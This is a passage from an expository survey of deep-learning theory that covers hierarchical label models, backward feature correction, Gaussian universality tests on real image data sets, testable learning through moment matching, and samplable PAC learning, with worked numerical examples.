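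In this residual network, each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Each layer has a random first matrix that stays fixed and a second matrix that training adjusts, so training a layer amounts to fitting a linear predictor on random features. The algorithm trains the layers in order, each on all the labels at once.

The first layer learns the simplest labels. The second cannot immediately learn the next level, because the outputs for the simplest labels may have the right sign but be close to zero, while the polynomial for the next level needs inputs near $1$ or $-1$. The proof therefore uses many layers to push these outputs toward $1$ or $-1$ with the polynomial $1.5z-0.5z^3$, which moves any value between 0 and 1 closer to 1.

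The number of layers $D$ must satisfy

$$D>r\Big(\Big\lceil\frac{\ln(8N|G|/\xi)}{\gamma}\Big\rceil+1\Big),\qquad \gamma=\frac1{32}\min\Big(\frac1B,\ \xi\Big).$$

Here $r$ is the number of levels, $N$ is the number of examples, and $|G|$ is the number of locations in each input that carry labels, such as the positions in a text. The polynomials' values lie between 1 and $B$ in size, and $\xi$ is the input error they can tolerate. With three levels, $B=5$, $\xi=0.1$, one location and a million examples, $\gamma=1/320$ and the logarithm is about 18.2. Each level then takes 5,825 layers, so the network needs more than 17,475 layers.

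Much of this depth probably comes from the proof technique. For $B=5$, the smallest correct output the sharpening step must handle is 0.05, and nine exact applications of the polynomial raise it to 0.98, but the proof guarantees only that each layer reduces the loss by about 0.3%. The accuracy guarantee is even looser. For the same numbers and $K=1$, the error bound exceeds $10^{17}$, even with all its other factors set to 1. Daniely acknowledges that the bounds are likely far from optimal.

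Daniely's main claim is that this class reaches the depth limit of efficient learning, whereas circuits of logarithmic depth could compute every model in earlier guarantees of this kind. For any circuit of polynomial size, one can build a learnable hierarchy in which every gate of the circuit, including its output, is a label.

This doesn't contradict the cryptographic hardness results, because those results concern learners that are given only the output. Learning is much easier when the value of every gate is given for every training example. It doesn't even require a network, since linear programming can fit each threshold function on products of up to $K$ simpler labels, starting with the labels that depend directly on the input. The theorem is an advance because it shows that a form of SGD can carry out a very deep computation, although the intermediate labels provide most of the steps.

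### Do people supply the intermediate labels?

Daniely argues that human labelling provides much of this supervision. People name wheels, windows and shapes as well as cars, and the internet contains vast numbers of such descriptions at every level of difficulty. On this view, large models succeed partly because their training data reveal parts of the procedure people use to reach their answers.

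The "brain dump" theorem formalizes the idea by modelling a labeller's brain as a circuit with $r$ levels of $d$ neurons, where each neuron depends on $K$ neurons in the level below. The labeller cannot describe the circuit but can give extra labels, each a majority vote of $k$ randomly chosen neurons at one level, some with their signs reversed. Every neuron slightly influences the votes it takes part in, so a weighted sum of enough votes reveals its value. The labels at the next level are then simple functions of the labels at this one, so the hierarchy exists with high probability.

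The number of extra labels per level must exceed $k^2d\ln|\mathcal X|$, times logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible inputs. With $d=1{,}000$ neurons per level, $k=3$ neurons per vote and $2^{1000}$ possible inputs, every training example needs more than six million labels per level. The theorem also assumes that labels are votes of random neurons, which is not how people choose words. It makes it plausible that partial and indirect hints can be enough, but provides little evidence about whether real annotations are such hints.

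Real data sets also rarely give each example all the labels that apply to it. A photograph of a dog is usually labeled "dog", but not also "animal", "fur" and "four legs". Daniely lists this as one of the main limitations. He says it is easy to show that some efficient algorithm learns these hierarchies from one positive label per example, but that it is an open question whether gradient training of a network does so.

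### Correcting lower layers from above

The layerwise proofs depend on lower layers that never need revision. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, studied targets for which this fails. In one of their examples, the target is

$$q+0.1\,(q+x_3^2)^2,\qquad\text{where}\quad q=x_1^4+2x_2^4.$$

Ideally, a lower layer would learn $q$, and a higher layer would reuse it to build the second term. But training the lower layer alone pushes it towards the best degree-4 fit to the whole target, which may be something like $(x_1^2+\sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2)^2+2x_2^4$. The feature that should depend only on $x_1$ now also depends on $x_3$. If the layer were frozen at this point, higher layers would build on the error.

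If all the layers train together, the higher layer gradually fits the second term. The lower layer then has to fit a remainder closer to $q$, and further training removes $x_3$ from its features. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction. In the terms of Ren, Dandi and colleagues, the target lacks a clean signal, so training the layers separately in sequence would not be enough.

"Backward Feature Correction" proves that a deep network with squared activations and skip connections can learn a smaller network of the same kind when trained with a variant of SGD. Training reaches any error $\varepsilon$ with time and examples polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$, for inputs drawn from a Gaussian or certain mixtures of Gaussians. Any kernel method needs far more, because a target with $L$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2^L$.

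The essential assumption is an information gap, meaning that each layer contributes much less to the target than the layer below. Let $\alpha_\ell$ be the size of layer $\ell$'s contribution. Once the first $\ell$ layers fit the target as well as they can, the features of each layer $j \le \ell$ have a squared error of order $(\alpha_{\ell+1}/\alpha_j)^2$. Suppose the contributions of layers 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The features of layer 2 then have a squared error of about 0.01 when training stops at layer 2, and about 0.0001 when it continues through layer 3.

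The theorem requires the number of layers to grow more slowly than $\log\log d$, which is only 4.3 (in base 2) for a million inputs. The target's layers must also be extremely narrow. In the paper's first, simplified version of the theorem, the second layer can have two neurons only if $d$ is at least $2^{81}$, or about $2.4\times10^{24}$. The training procedure adds several special penalties and splits each layer's weights into a large and a small copy that must agree. It also needs the values $\alpha_\ell$ and the pattern of connections, which the learner can find by trying many combinations.

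The experiments use more familiar networks. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer of AlexNet for 80 passes over the data (epochs), until its features stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together, the first layer's features improved again. They also compared joint and layerwise training on VGG-19 and a 34-layer wide residual network. Layerwise training was already worse at the second hidden layer, and at moderate widths its test accuracy stopped improving after the third layer.

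These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate its mechanism. A lower layer might improve under joint training simply because it no longer has to make the classes separable by itself. On ImageNet, Belilovsky and colleagues used temporary classifiers with their own hidden layers, which would help under either explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li do not count that method as layerwise training, since the temporary classifier can correct the layer below it. Mansur and Zylberberg later found that very wide layers can nearly close the gap, which suggests that the amount of correction a network needs depends on its shape.

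### Results for three layers

Theorists can describe what depth contributes more precisely for three-layer networks. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) considers Gaussian inputs and targets that reduce the dimension in stages. In Dai and Bruna's summary, a linear map first reduces the $d$ inputs to $d^{\epsilon}$ hidden directions for some $\epsilon<1$. A weighted sum of polynomials in these directions then gives a single number, and the label is a function of that number.

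A three-layer network trained one layer at a time can follow the same stages. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\epsilon=1/2$, there are 100 hidden directions. Once the first layer has learned them, the second layer's problem is much smaller, because a general quadratic function of 100 variables has 5,050 coefficients, while one of 10,000 variables has about 50 million. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* compares this to coarse-graining in physics, where a description of a system keeps fewer variables at each larger scale.

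The paper also defines deeper targets of this type and conjectures that they require matching depth. According to Ren, Dandi and colleagues, the analysis of these targets gives only a partial, conditional guarantee that training finds the hidden directions to some extent.

Dai and Bruna's model of patches, in contrast, allows both layers to train at once. They also describe a companion result for any fixed number of levels $K$, where the input has $d^K$ coordinates and online SGD finds all $K$ hidden directions from about $d^{K-1}$ examples. With $K=3$ and $d=100$, the input has a million coordinates and SGD needs on the order of 10,000 examples. However, training in the companion result maximizes the correlation between the network and the target instead of minimizing the squared error. It also requires a favourable starting point, which a random start provides with a probability that does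 not shrink as $d$ grows. Both results require a non-linear function with information exponent 1, so the lowest level of the hierarchy already has a strong signal.

### Hierarchical targets that stay hard

A hierarchy alone does not make a target function learnable. Every logic circuit is a hierarchy of simple functions, and some circuits compute cryptographic functions that no known efficient method can learn from inputs and outputs.

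In a small-scale example, Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules of their model so that every block at every level occurs equally often under every label. The label frequencies then no longer distinguish synonyms from other blocks. They kept the tree, the number of rules and the architecture the same. Convolutional networks of the right depth did little better than random guessing on new inputs, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. With two labels, two symbols and two rules per symbol, the modified model is the parity problem.

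These experiments concern networks trained by SGD, and another algorithm may succeed where they fail, as Gaussian elimination does for parities. There is also theoretical evidence of difficulty. Ren, Dandi and colleagues warn that hierarchical targets can be hard even for deep networks when the label is not correlated with the lower levels, and they cite work by Rupert Li and Elchanan Mossel on lower bounds for learning such functions.

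The positive theorems all require the training data to contain information about the hierarchy. This information is the correlation between blocks and labels in the random hierarchy model, and the list of intermediate labels in Daniely's model.

### Do images and text have such a hierarchy?

Linguists have long described sentences with context-free grammars, in which symbols turn into strings of other symbols. The random hierarchy model is a very regular special case. It requires every symbol to produce exactly $s$ others, although phrases of the same kind can differ in length, as "the dog" and "the old brown dog" do. It also allows no string to have two parents, which rules out words like "duck" that can be a noun or a verb. Images don't divide naturally into blocks as the model's inputs do, since an object can lie across any boundary.

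Cagnetta and colleagues made a rough estimate for CIFAR-10, assuming three levels ($L$) and between 5 and 15 rules per symbol ($m$). With ten classes ($n_c$), the formula $n_cm^L$ gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need on this data set. The agreement is weak evidence because the inputs to the formula are guesses. With four levels, the range would be about 6,000 to 500,000.

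Measurements inside trained image networks offer indirect support. Cagnetta and colleagues cite several studies in which deeper layers respond less to changes that do not affect the label, such as a slight smooth distortion of the image. A network that replaced synonyms with their common parent would show this pattern, but so would one that had only learned to ignore small distortions.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested their information gap on the CIFAR data sets with networks of 16 depths. On CIFAR-10, a network with two hidden layers classified more than 75% of the images correctly, while going from seven layers to eight added less than one percentage point. This fits the assumption that higher levels contribute less and less. Such shrinking gains are also expected on any data set where accuracy is approaching its limit, and they don't show that the later layers build on features from the earlier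 ones as the target network does.

Real data may also be easy to learn for reasons unrelated to hierarchy. Cornacchia and Massoulié cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary in only about 15 independent directions, and CIFAR-10 images in about 50. In their model, many input coordinates are noisy copies of a few hidden variables, as when a single biological process regulates a whole group of genes, and a shallow network can learn from such data efficiently. A deep network's success on photographs could therefore depend partly on redundancy that takes little depth to exploit. Cagnetta and colleagues had already argued that kernel methods can exploit low dimension too, so low dimension cannot explain why deep networks outperform them.

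Cagnetta and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which one exchanges synonyms in text and measures at which layer the exchange stops changing a language model's internal representation. Another, proposed by Daniely but left for future work, would search large sets of labels for an explicit hierarchy in which each label is a simple function of simpler ones.

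## Checking whether real data meet the assumption

Tests for a hierarchy in images and text have mostly been proposed rather than run, but researchers have studied the Gaussian assumption in detail. Some calculate how well a model would perform on Gaussian inputs and compare this with its performance on real images. Others design algorithms that check the training data and return no result if the data fail the check.

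### Gaussian predictions for artificial images

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as it receives more data. Gaussian universality means that the curve stays the same if Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance replace the real ones. For images, the Gaussian inputs keep the mean and variance of every pixel and the correlation between every pair of pixels, but nothing else about the images.

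In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) explain why this can work for a depth-2 student and teacher. The student's error depends on the inputs only through the weighted sums inside both networks' hidden neurons (four sums if each network has two hidden neurons). Each sum adds up many weakly correlated coordinates, so it can be close to Gaussian even if the coordinates are not. Goldt and colleagues proved this for inputs from a one-layer generator under conditions on the weights, and conjectured it for deep generators.

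In one experiment, a generator with about 6.3 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, turned Gaussian noise into images of 3,072 numbers each. A random two-neuron teacher computed each label from the noise that produced the image. The Gaussian theory closely predicted the error during a single run of SGD on both layers of the student. But the images were artificial, and the labels were unrelated to what the images showed.

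### Real images and least squares

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) used real images and labels in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*. They used ridge regression to separate odd from even digits in MNIST, and clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The Gaussian predictions agreed closely with the measured squared error whether the inputs were random features, scattering features or the hidden layer of a trained network. Deviations appeared only when the training sample approached the size of the whole data set.

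Ridge regression has an explicit solution, which shows why it tolerates non-Gaussian data. From $n$ examples with penalty $\lambda$, the weights are

$$\hat w=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i,$$

and the squared error on new data is

$$\mathbb E[y^2]-2\langle\hat w,\mathbb E[yx]\rangle+\hat w^\top\,\mathbb E[xx^\top]\,\hat w.$$

Both formulas contain only averages of products of two quantities. Random sampling makes the averages in the first formula fluctuate, but for a broad class of distributions these fluctuations have nearly the same effect as they do for Gaussian inputs. Loureiro and colleagues measured the population averages on all 70,000 images, so their Gaussian model already included the real correlation between each feature and the label.

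### Where the predictions fail

The theory's predictions stopped matching the results when Loureiro and colleagues counted classification mistakes on Fashion-MNIST instead of measuring squared error. The theory also failed for logistic regression on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and other objects. It had worked for logistic regression on artificial CIFAR-like images labelled by a teacher network, but both the images and the labels differed from the real ones, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the failure.

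Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, labelled real images with a random linear teacher. When the images were first passed through a random-feature map, the Gaussian predictions matched the training and test errors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, for both ridge and logistic regression. On raw or wavelet-transformed CIFAR-10 images, the predictions for ridge regression matched the training error but clearly not the test error. Pesce and colleagues suspect that some groups of images vary much more than others, and that random features even out this difference.

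They also found that a small correlation between the labels and the groups in the data is enough to change the errors. For example, suppose the data form two Gaussian clusters with identity covariance, centred one unit on either side of the origin, with noiseless linear labels that depend only on the direction joining the centres. With 1.2 examples per coordinate and a ridge penalty of 0.7, their formula gives a test error 11% below that for a single Gaussian with the covariance of one cluster. A single Gaussian with the covariance of the whole mixture gives exactly the same ridge error as the mixture, so in this case the discrepancy comes from choosing the wrong covariance.

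Matching the overall covariance is not enough for losses other than squared error. In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) trained linear predictors on data whose coordinates had two-peaked distributions, using a weighted mix of squared and absolute error as the loss. Gaussian stand-ins predicted the test error when the loss was squared error alone, but not when it included absolute error. On MNIST, with 3s and 6s in one class and 4s and 7s in the other, stand-ins with the right mean and covariance also mispredicted classification performance.

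Most weighted sums of pixels may look Gaussian, but training can select an unusual one. It favors a sum that separates the classes, and the distribution of that sum can have several peaks. Yaakoubi and colleagues approximate this sum by the one that uses the average learned weights, plus independent Gaussian noise. This approximation tracked the results on MNIST, although its derivation relies on a conjectured extension of a theorem about Gaussian data.

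More complicated images can be closer to Gaussian than simple ones. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) tested a formula derived for Gaussian data on 8,000 examples from each of four data sets. The formula worked best on CIFAR-10, followed by photographs of house numbers, MNIST and a table of mushroom characteristics. In plots, the data's main directions of variation look less Gaussian in the same order, but the paper offers no precise measure of when data are "Gaussian enough".

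### Why feature learning is more sensitive

Most of these successes involve training a linear predictor on fixed features, whereas the theorems about teacher networks and single-index models concern hidden neurons that change. While a network's outputs are still small, gradient descent on the squared loss moves a hidden neuron with weights $w$ and smooth activation $\sigma$ in proportion to

$$\mathbb E[y\,\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,x]=\sigma'(0)\,\mathbb E[yx]+\sigma''(0)\,\mathbb E[y\langle w,x\rangle x]+\cdots$$

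Ridge regression uses only the first average on the right. The later averages involve products of three or more quantities, and the covariance does not determine them. In theorems for Gaussian inputs, these averages are calculated from Hermite polynomials, and the results can be wrong for other inputs with the same covariance. For example, the target $z^3-3z$ can become linear when coin flips replace the Gaussian inputs.

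Training can destroy Gaussian universality that held at the start. Pesce and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Jimmy Ba and colleagues for random features whose first layer is then trained. The Gaussian description still holds after a fixed number of gradient steps, but fails if the number of steps grows with the dimension. Cornacchia and Massoulié cite studies in which networks outperform random features when the signal lies in the inputs' higher-order moments, which Gaussian substitutes for the data don't preserve.

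The experiment by Goldt and colleagues shows that Gaussian predictions can remain accurate when both layers are trained. Their teacher's weights were random, though, so its labels lacked the special connection to the structure of the images that real labels usually have. Accurate ridge predictions on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that theorems about learning features from Gaussian inputs apply to MNIST.

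### Learning with a built-in test

When labels are noisy, the error on fresh examples does not show whether the algorithm worked, so measuring it does not replace checking the assumption. Suppose a learner is guaranteed an error within 0.01 of the best possible for its class when the inputs meet its assumption, and its predictor is wrong on 25% of fresh examples. The best predictor in the class may be almost as bad, in which case the learner met its guarantee. The same error rate could also mean that some predictor is nearly perfect and the learner missed it because the inputs violated the assumption.

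Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed pairing the learner with a test, an approach now known as testable learning. The pair must satisfy two conditions:

- For any distribution of examples, it is unlikely that the test accepts and the learner still misses its error guarantee.
- If the inputs really follow the assumed distribution, the test probably accepts.

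The second condition rules out a test that always rejects. Neither condition requires the test to distinguish Gaussian data from all other data, which no test can do from a finite sample. Suppose a test uses $m$ examples, each picked at random from a fixed list of $100m^2$ points that were drawn from a Gaussian. The chance that the sample contains any point twice is below 1%, and without repeats it looks exactly like a Gaussian sample. Yet the data distribution is as far from Gaussian as possible in total variation distance, because all its probability lies on finitely many points. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes that testable learning avoids this impossibility. The test only has to rule out departures from the Gaussian that would harm the learner.

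### Comparing moments

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's main example is the halfspace, a rule that labels an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. An adversary may corrupt some of the labels. A moment is the average of a product of coordinates, such as $x_1^2x_2$, and its degree is the number of factors, here three. For inputs with $n$ coordinates, the procedure is as follows.

1. Check that no coordinate exceeds a certain cutoff too often, and reject the data if one does.
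2. Draw new examples and discard those with a coordinate beyond the cutoff, since a few huge values could otherwise dominate the averages.
3. Compute every moment up to some degree $\Delta$.
4. Compare each with its value for a standard Gaussian, and reject if any differs by more than $1/(2n^\Delta)$.
5. If the data pass, fit a polynomial to the labels by minimizing the average absolute error, and use a threshold on its value to predict the class.

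A Gaussian moment is zero if any coordinate appears an odd number of times. Otherwise it is a product, for example 1 for $x_1^2x_2^2$ and 3 for $x_1^4$. Fair coin flips with values $\pm1$ match the Gaussian on every moment up to degree 3. At degree 4, the average of $x_1^4$ is 1 instead of 3, so the test rejects them.

### Why low moments are enough

The clearest explanation comes from Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*. Let $f$ be a halfspace with values $\pm1$. Suppose that two polynomials of degree $k$ enclose it, so that $p_l(x)\le f(x)\le p_u(x)$ for every $x$, and that each is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ on average under the Gaussian. For any distribution of inputs,

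$$\mathbb E|f-p_l|=\mathbb E[f-p_l]\le\mathbb E[p_u-p_l].$$

The right-hand side is the average of a polynomial, so it is a weighted sum of moments up to degree $k$. It is at most $2\varepsilon$ under the Gaussian, and therefore under every distribution that shares those moments. The polynomial $p_l$ therefore stays close to the halfspace on any data that pass the test, and polynomial regression can find a predictor that does nearly as well as the best halfspace.

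The polynomials must enclose $f$ because an ordinary approximation $p$ only makes the average of $|f-p|$ small under the Gaussian. Since $|f-p|$ is not a polynomial, its average can change even if all the low moments stay the same. The coefficients must also be small, because an error of $\delta$ in each moment can change the bound by $\delta$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Gollakota and colleagues proved that enclosing polynomials with small enough coefficients exist exactly when approximate agreement of the low moments fixes the average of $f$ to within $\varepsilon$.

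This gives a test for any rule that combines a constant number of halfspaces, such as a depth-2 network with a yes-or-no output and a few hidden neurons that jump from 0 to 1. The target distribution does not have to be Gaussian, but its low-degree moments must be known. The method also covers constant-depth logic circuits when the inputs are uniformly random bits.

It fails for some classes that polynomials approximate well under the Gaussian, such as convex sets, where a point's label is whether it lies inside the set. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan again drew the data at random from a long list of Gaussian points. In high dimensions, after removing a small fraction of the list, no remaining point lies in the convex hull of the others. The hull of any subset then excludes all the rest, so a convex set can give these points any labels, and a learner cannot predict the label of a point it has not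 seen. They proved that every tester-learner pair for convex sets takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$, although learning under a trusted Gaussian assumption takes only about $n^{\sqrt n}$ for a fixed error.

### The price of a certificate

MNIST images have 784 pixels, which gives about 15.9 billion moments up to degree 4. The tolerance in step 4 would be about $1.3\times10^{-12}$. Since sampling error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, measuring the moments to that precision would take on the order of $10^{24}$ images.

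Degree 4 is also far too low for a useful guarantee. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's formula, $\Delta=\varepsilon^{-4}\ln^4(1/\varepsilon)$, gives a degree of about 281,000 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Gollakota and colleagues reduced the degree to order $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If constants are ignored too, the degree is 100 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, which means more than $10^{130}$ moments. The best known algorithms for learning halfspaces with arbitrary label noise need a similar degree even when the inputs are certainly Gaussian, so the test is not the main reason the degree is so high.

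Images would fail the test in any case. Suppose a pixel is black in 5% of images and white in the rest. When its values are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the average of their fourth powers is about 18, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. But rejection would not show that the algorithm fails on images, because the definition allows a test to reject any data that do not follow the assumed distribution, including data on which the algorithm works well.

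### Faster tests, networks and shifted data

Much faster tests are possible for a weaker guarantee. In 2023 Gollakota, Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Vasilyan gave a tester-learner for halfspaces that runs in time polynomial in the dimension and $1/\varepsilon$. With adversarial label noise and a Gaussian target distribution, the learner's error is at most a constant times that of the best halfspace, plus $\varepsilon$. The test checks moments and also runs checks that use the labels, and the learner is a form of SGD.

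A more basic difficulty is that no finite sample is enough to certify learning for the whole class of networks of unlimited width. Gollakota and colleagues proved that testable learning requires, up to a square, as many examples as it takes before the class can no longer fit random labels well. Rademacher complexity measures this ability to fit random labels. Networks of unlimited width can fit them on any number of distinct inputs, so any such guarantee has to limit the width or the size of the weights.

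Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan extended the idea in 2024 to distribution shift, where a predictor's inputs in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. It must either reject or return a predictor with low error on the new inputs, provided that some function in the class fits both distributions. If the two input distributions are the same, it must accept. This is closer to a practical need because the test compares two samples that a user has. The theorems still require an assumption about the training inputs, such as that they follow a Gaussian distribution.

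In 2025 Gautam Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues applied this approach to neural networks. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped activations, if the training inputs are bounded and their higher moments are not too large compared with their lower ones. The algorithm is a kernel method, so it certifies the predictor it produces, not a network trained with SGD.

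### Data that an efficient process can produce

Another response is to assume so little that testing seems unnecessary. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) study samplable PAC learning, a model from 1993 in which the inputs must come from a distribution that some efficient procedure can generate from random bits, though the learner may not know the procedure. They argue that real data should satisfy this condition, because a distribution that takes impossibly long to sample from would not arise in practice. Valiant's original model also requires the learner to succeed on such distributions.

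Blanc and colleagues proved that the extra condition can reduce the number of examples from exponential to polynomial. Their proof uses a huge set of bit strings $H$, called an evasive set. A small circuit that samples strings can store a few members of $H$ and output those, but it almost never outputs any other member. Functions in the class to be learned can take any values on $H$ and are 0 everywhere else.

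If the inputs can be uniform on $H$, the learner has to see a large share of $H$, because the label of one member gives no information about the labels of the others. If an efficient circuit generates the inputs, only a limited number of members occur often, and the learner can memorize their labels and answer 0 for everything else. For strings of 1,000 bits, a circuit of size one million and an error of order 0.01, this takes about $10^{11}$ examples, ignoring constants, even though $H$ can have more than $10^{298}$ members.

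The functions in this class are too complicated for any circuit of reasonable size to compute. For functions that small circuits can compute, Blanc and colleagues prove a similar gap in running time, but they have to assume that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist and that some evasive set has an efficient membership test. The second assumption is new, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

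Assuming that data can be sampled efficiently does not remove the known obstacles to learning neural networks. The cryptographic hardness proofs all use inputs that are quick to generate, whether those inputs encode lists of seed positions, encrypt random bits or follow a Gaussian distribution. An efficient learner for these networks would need a stronger assumption about the data.
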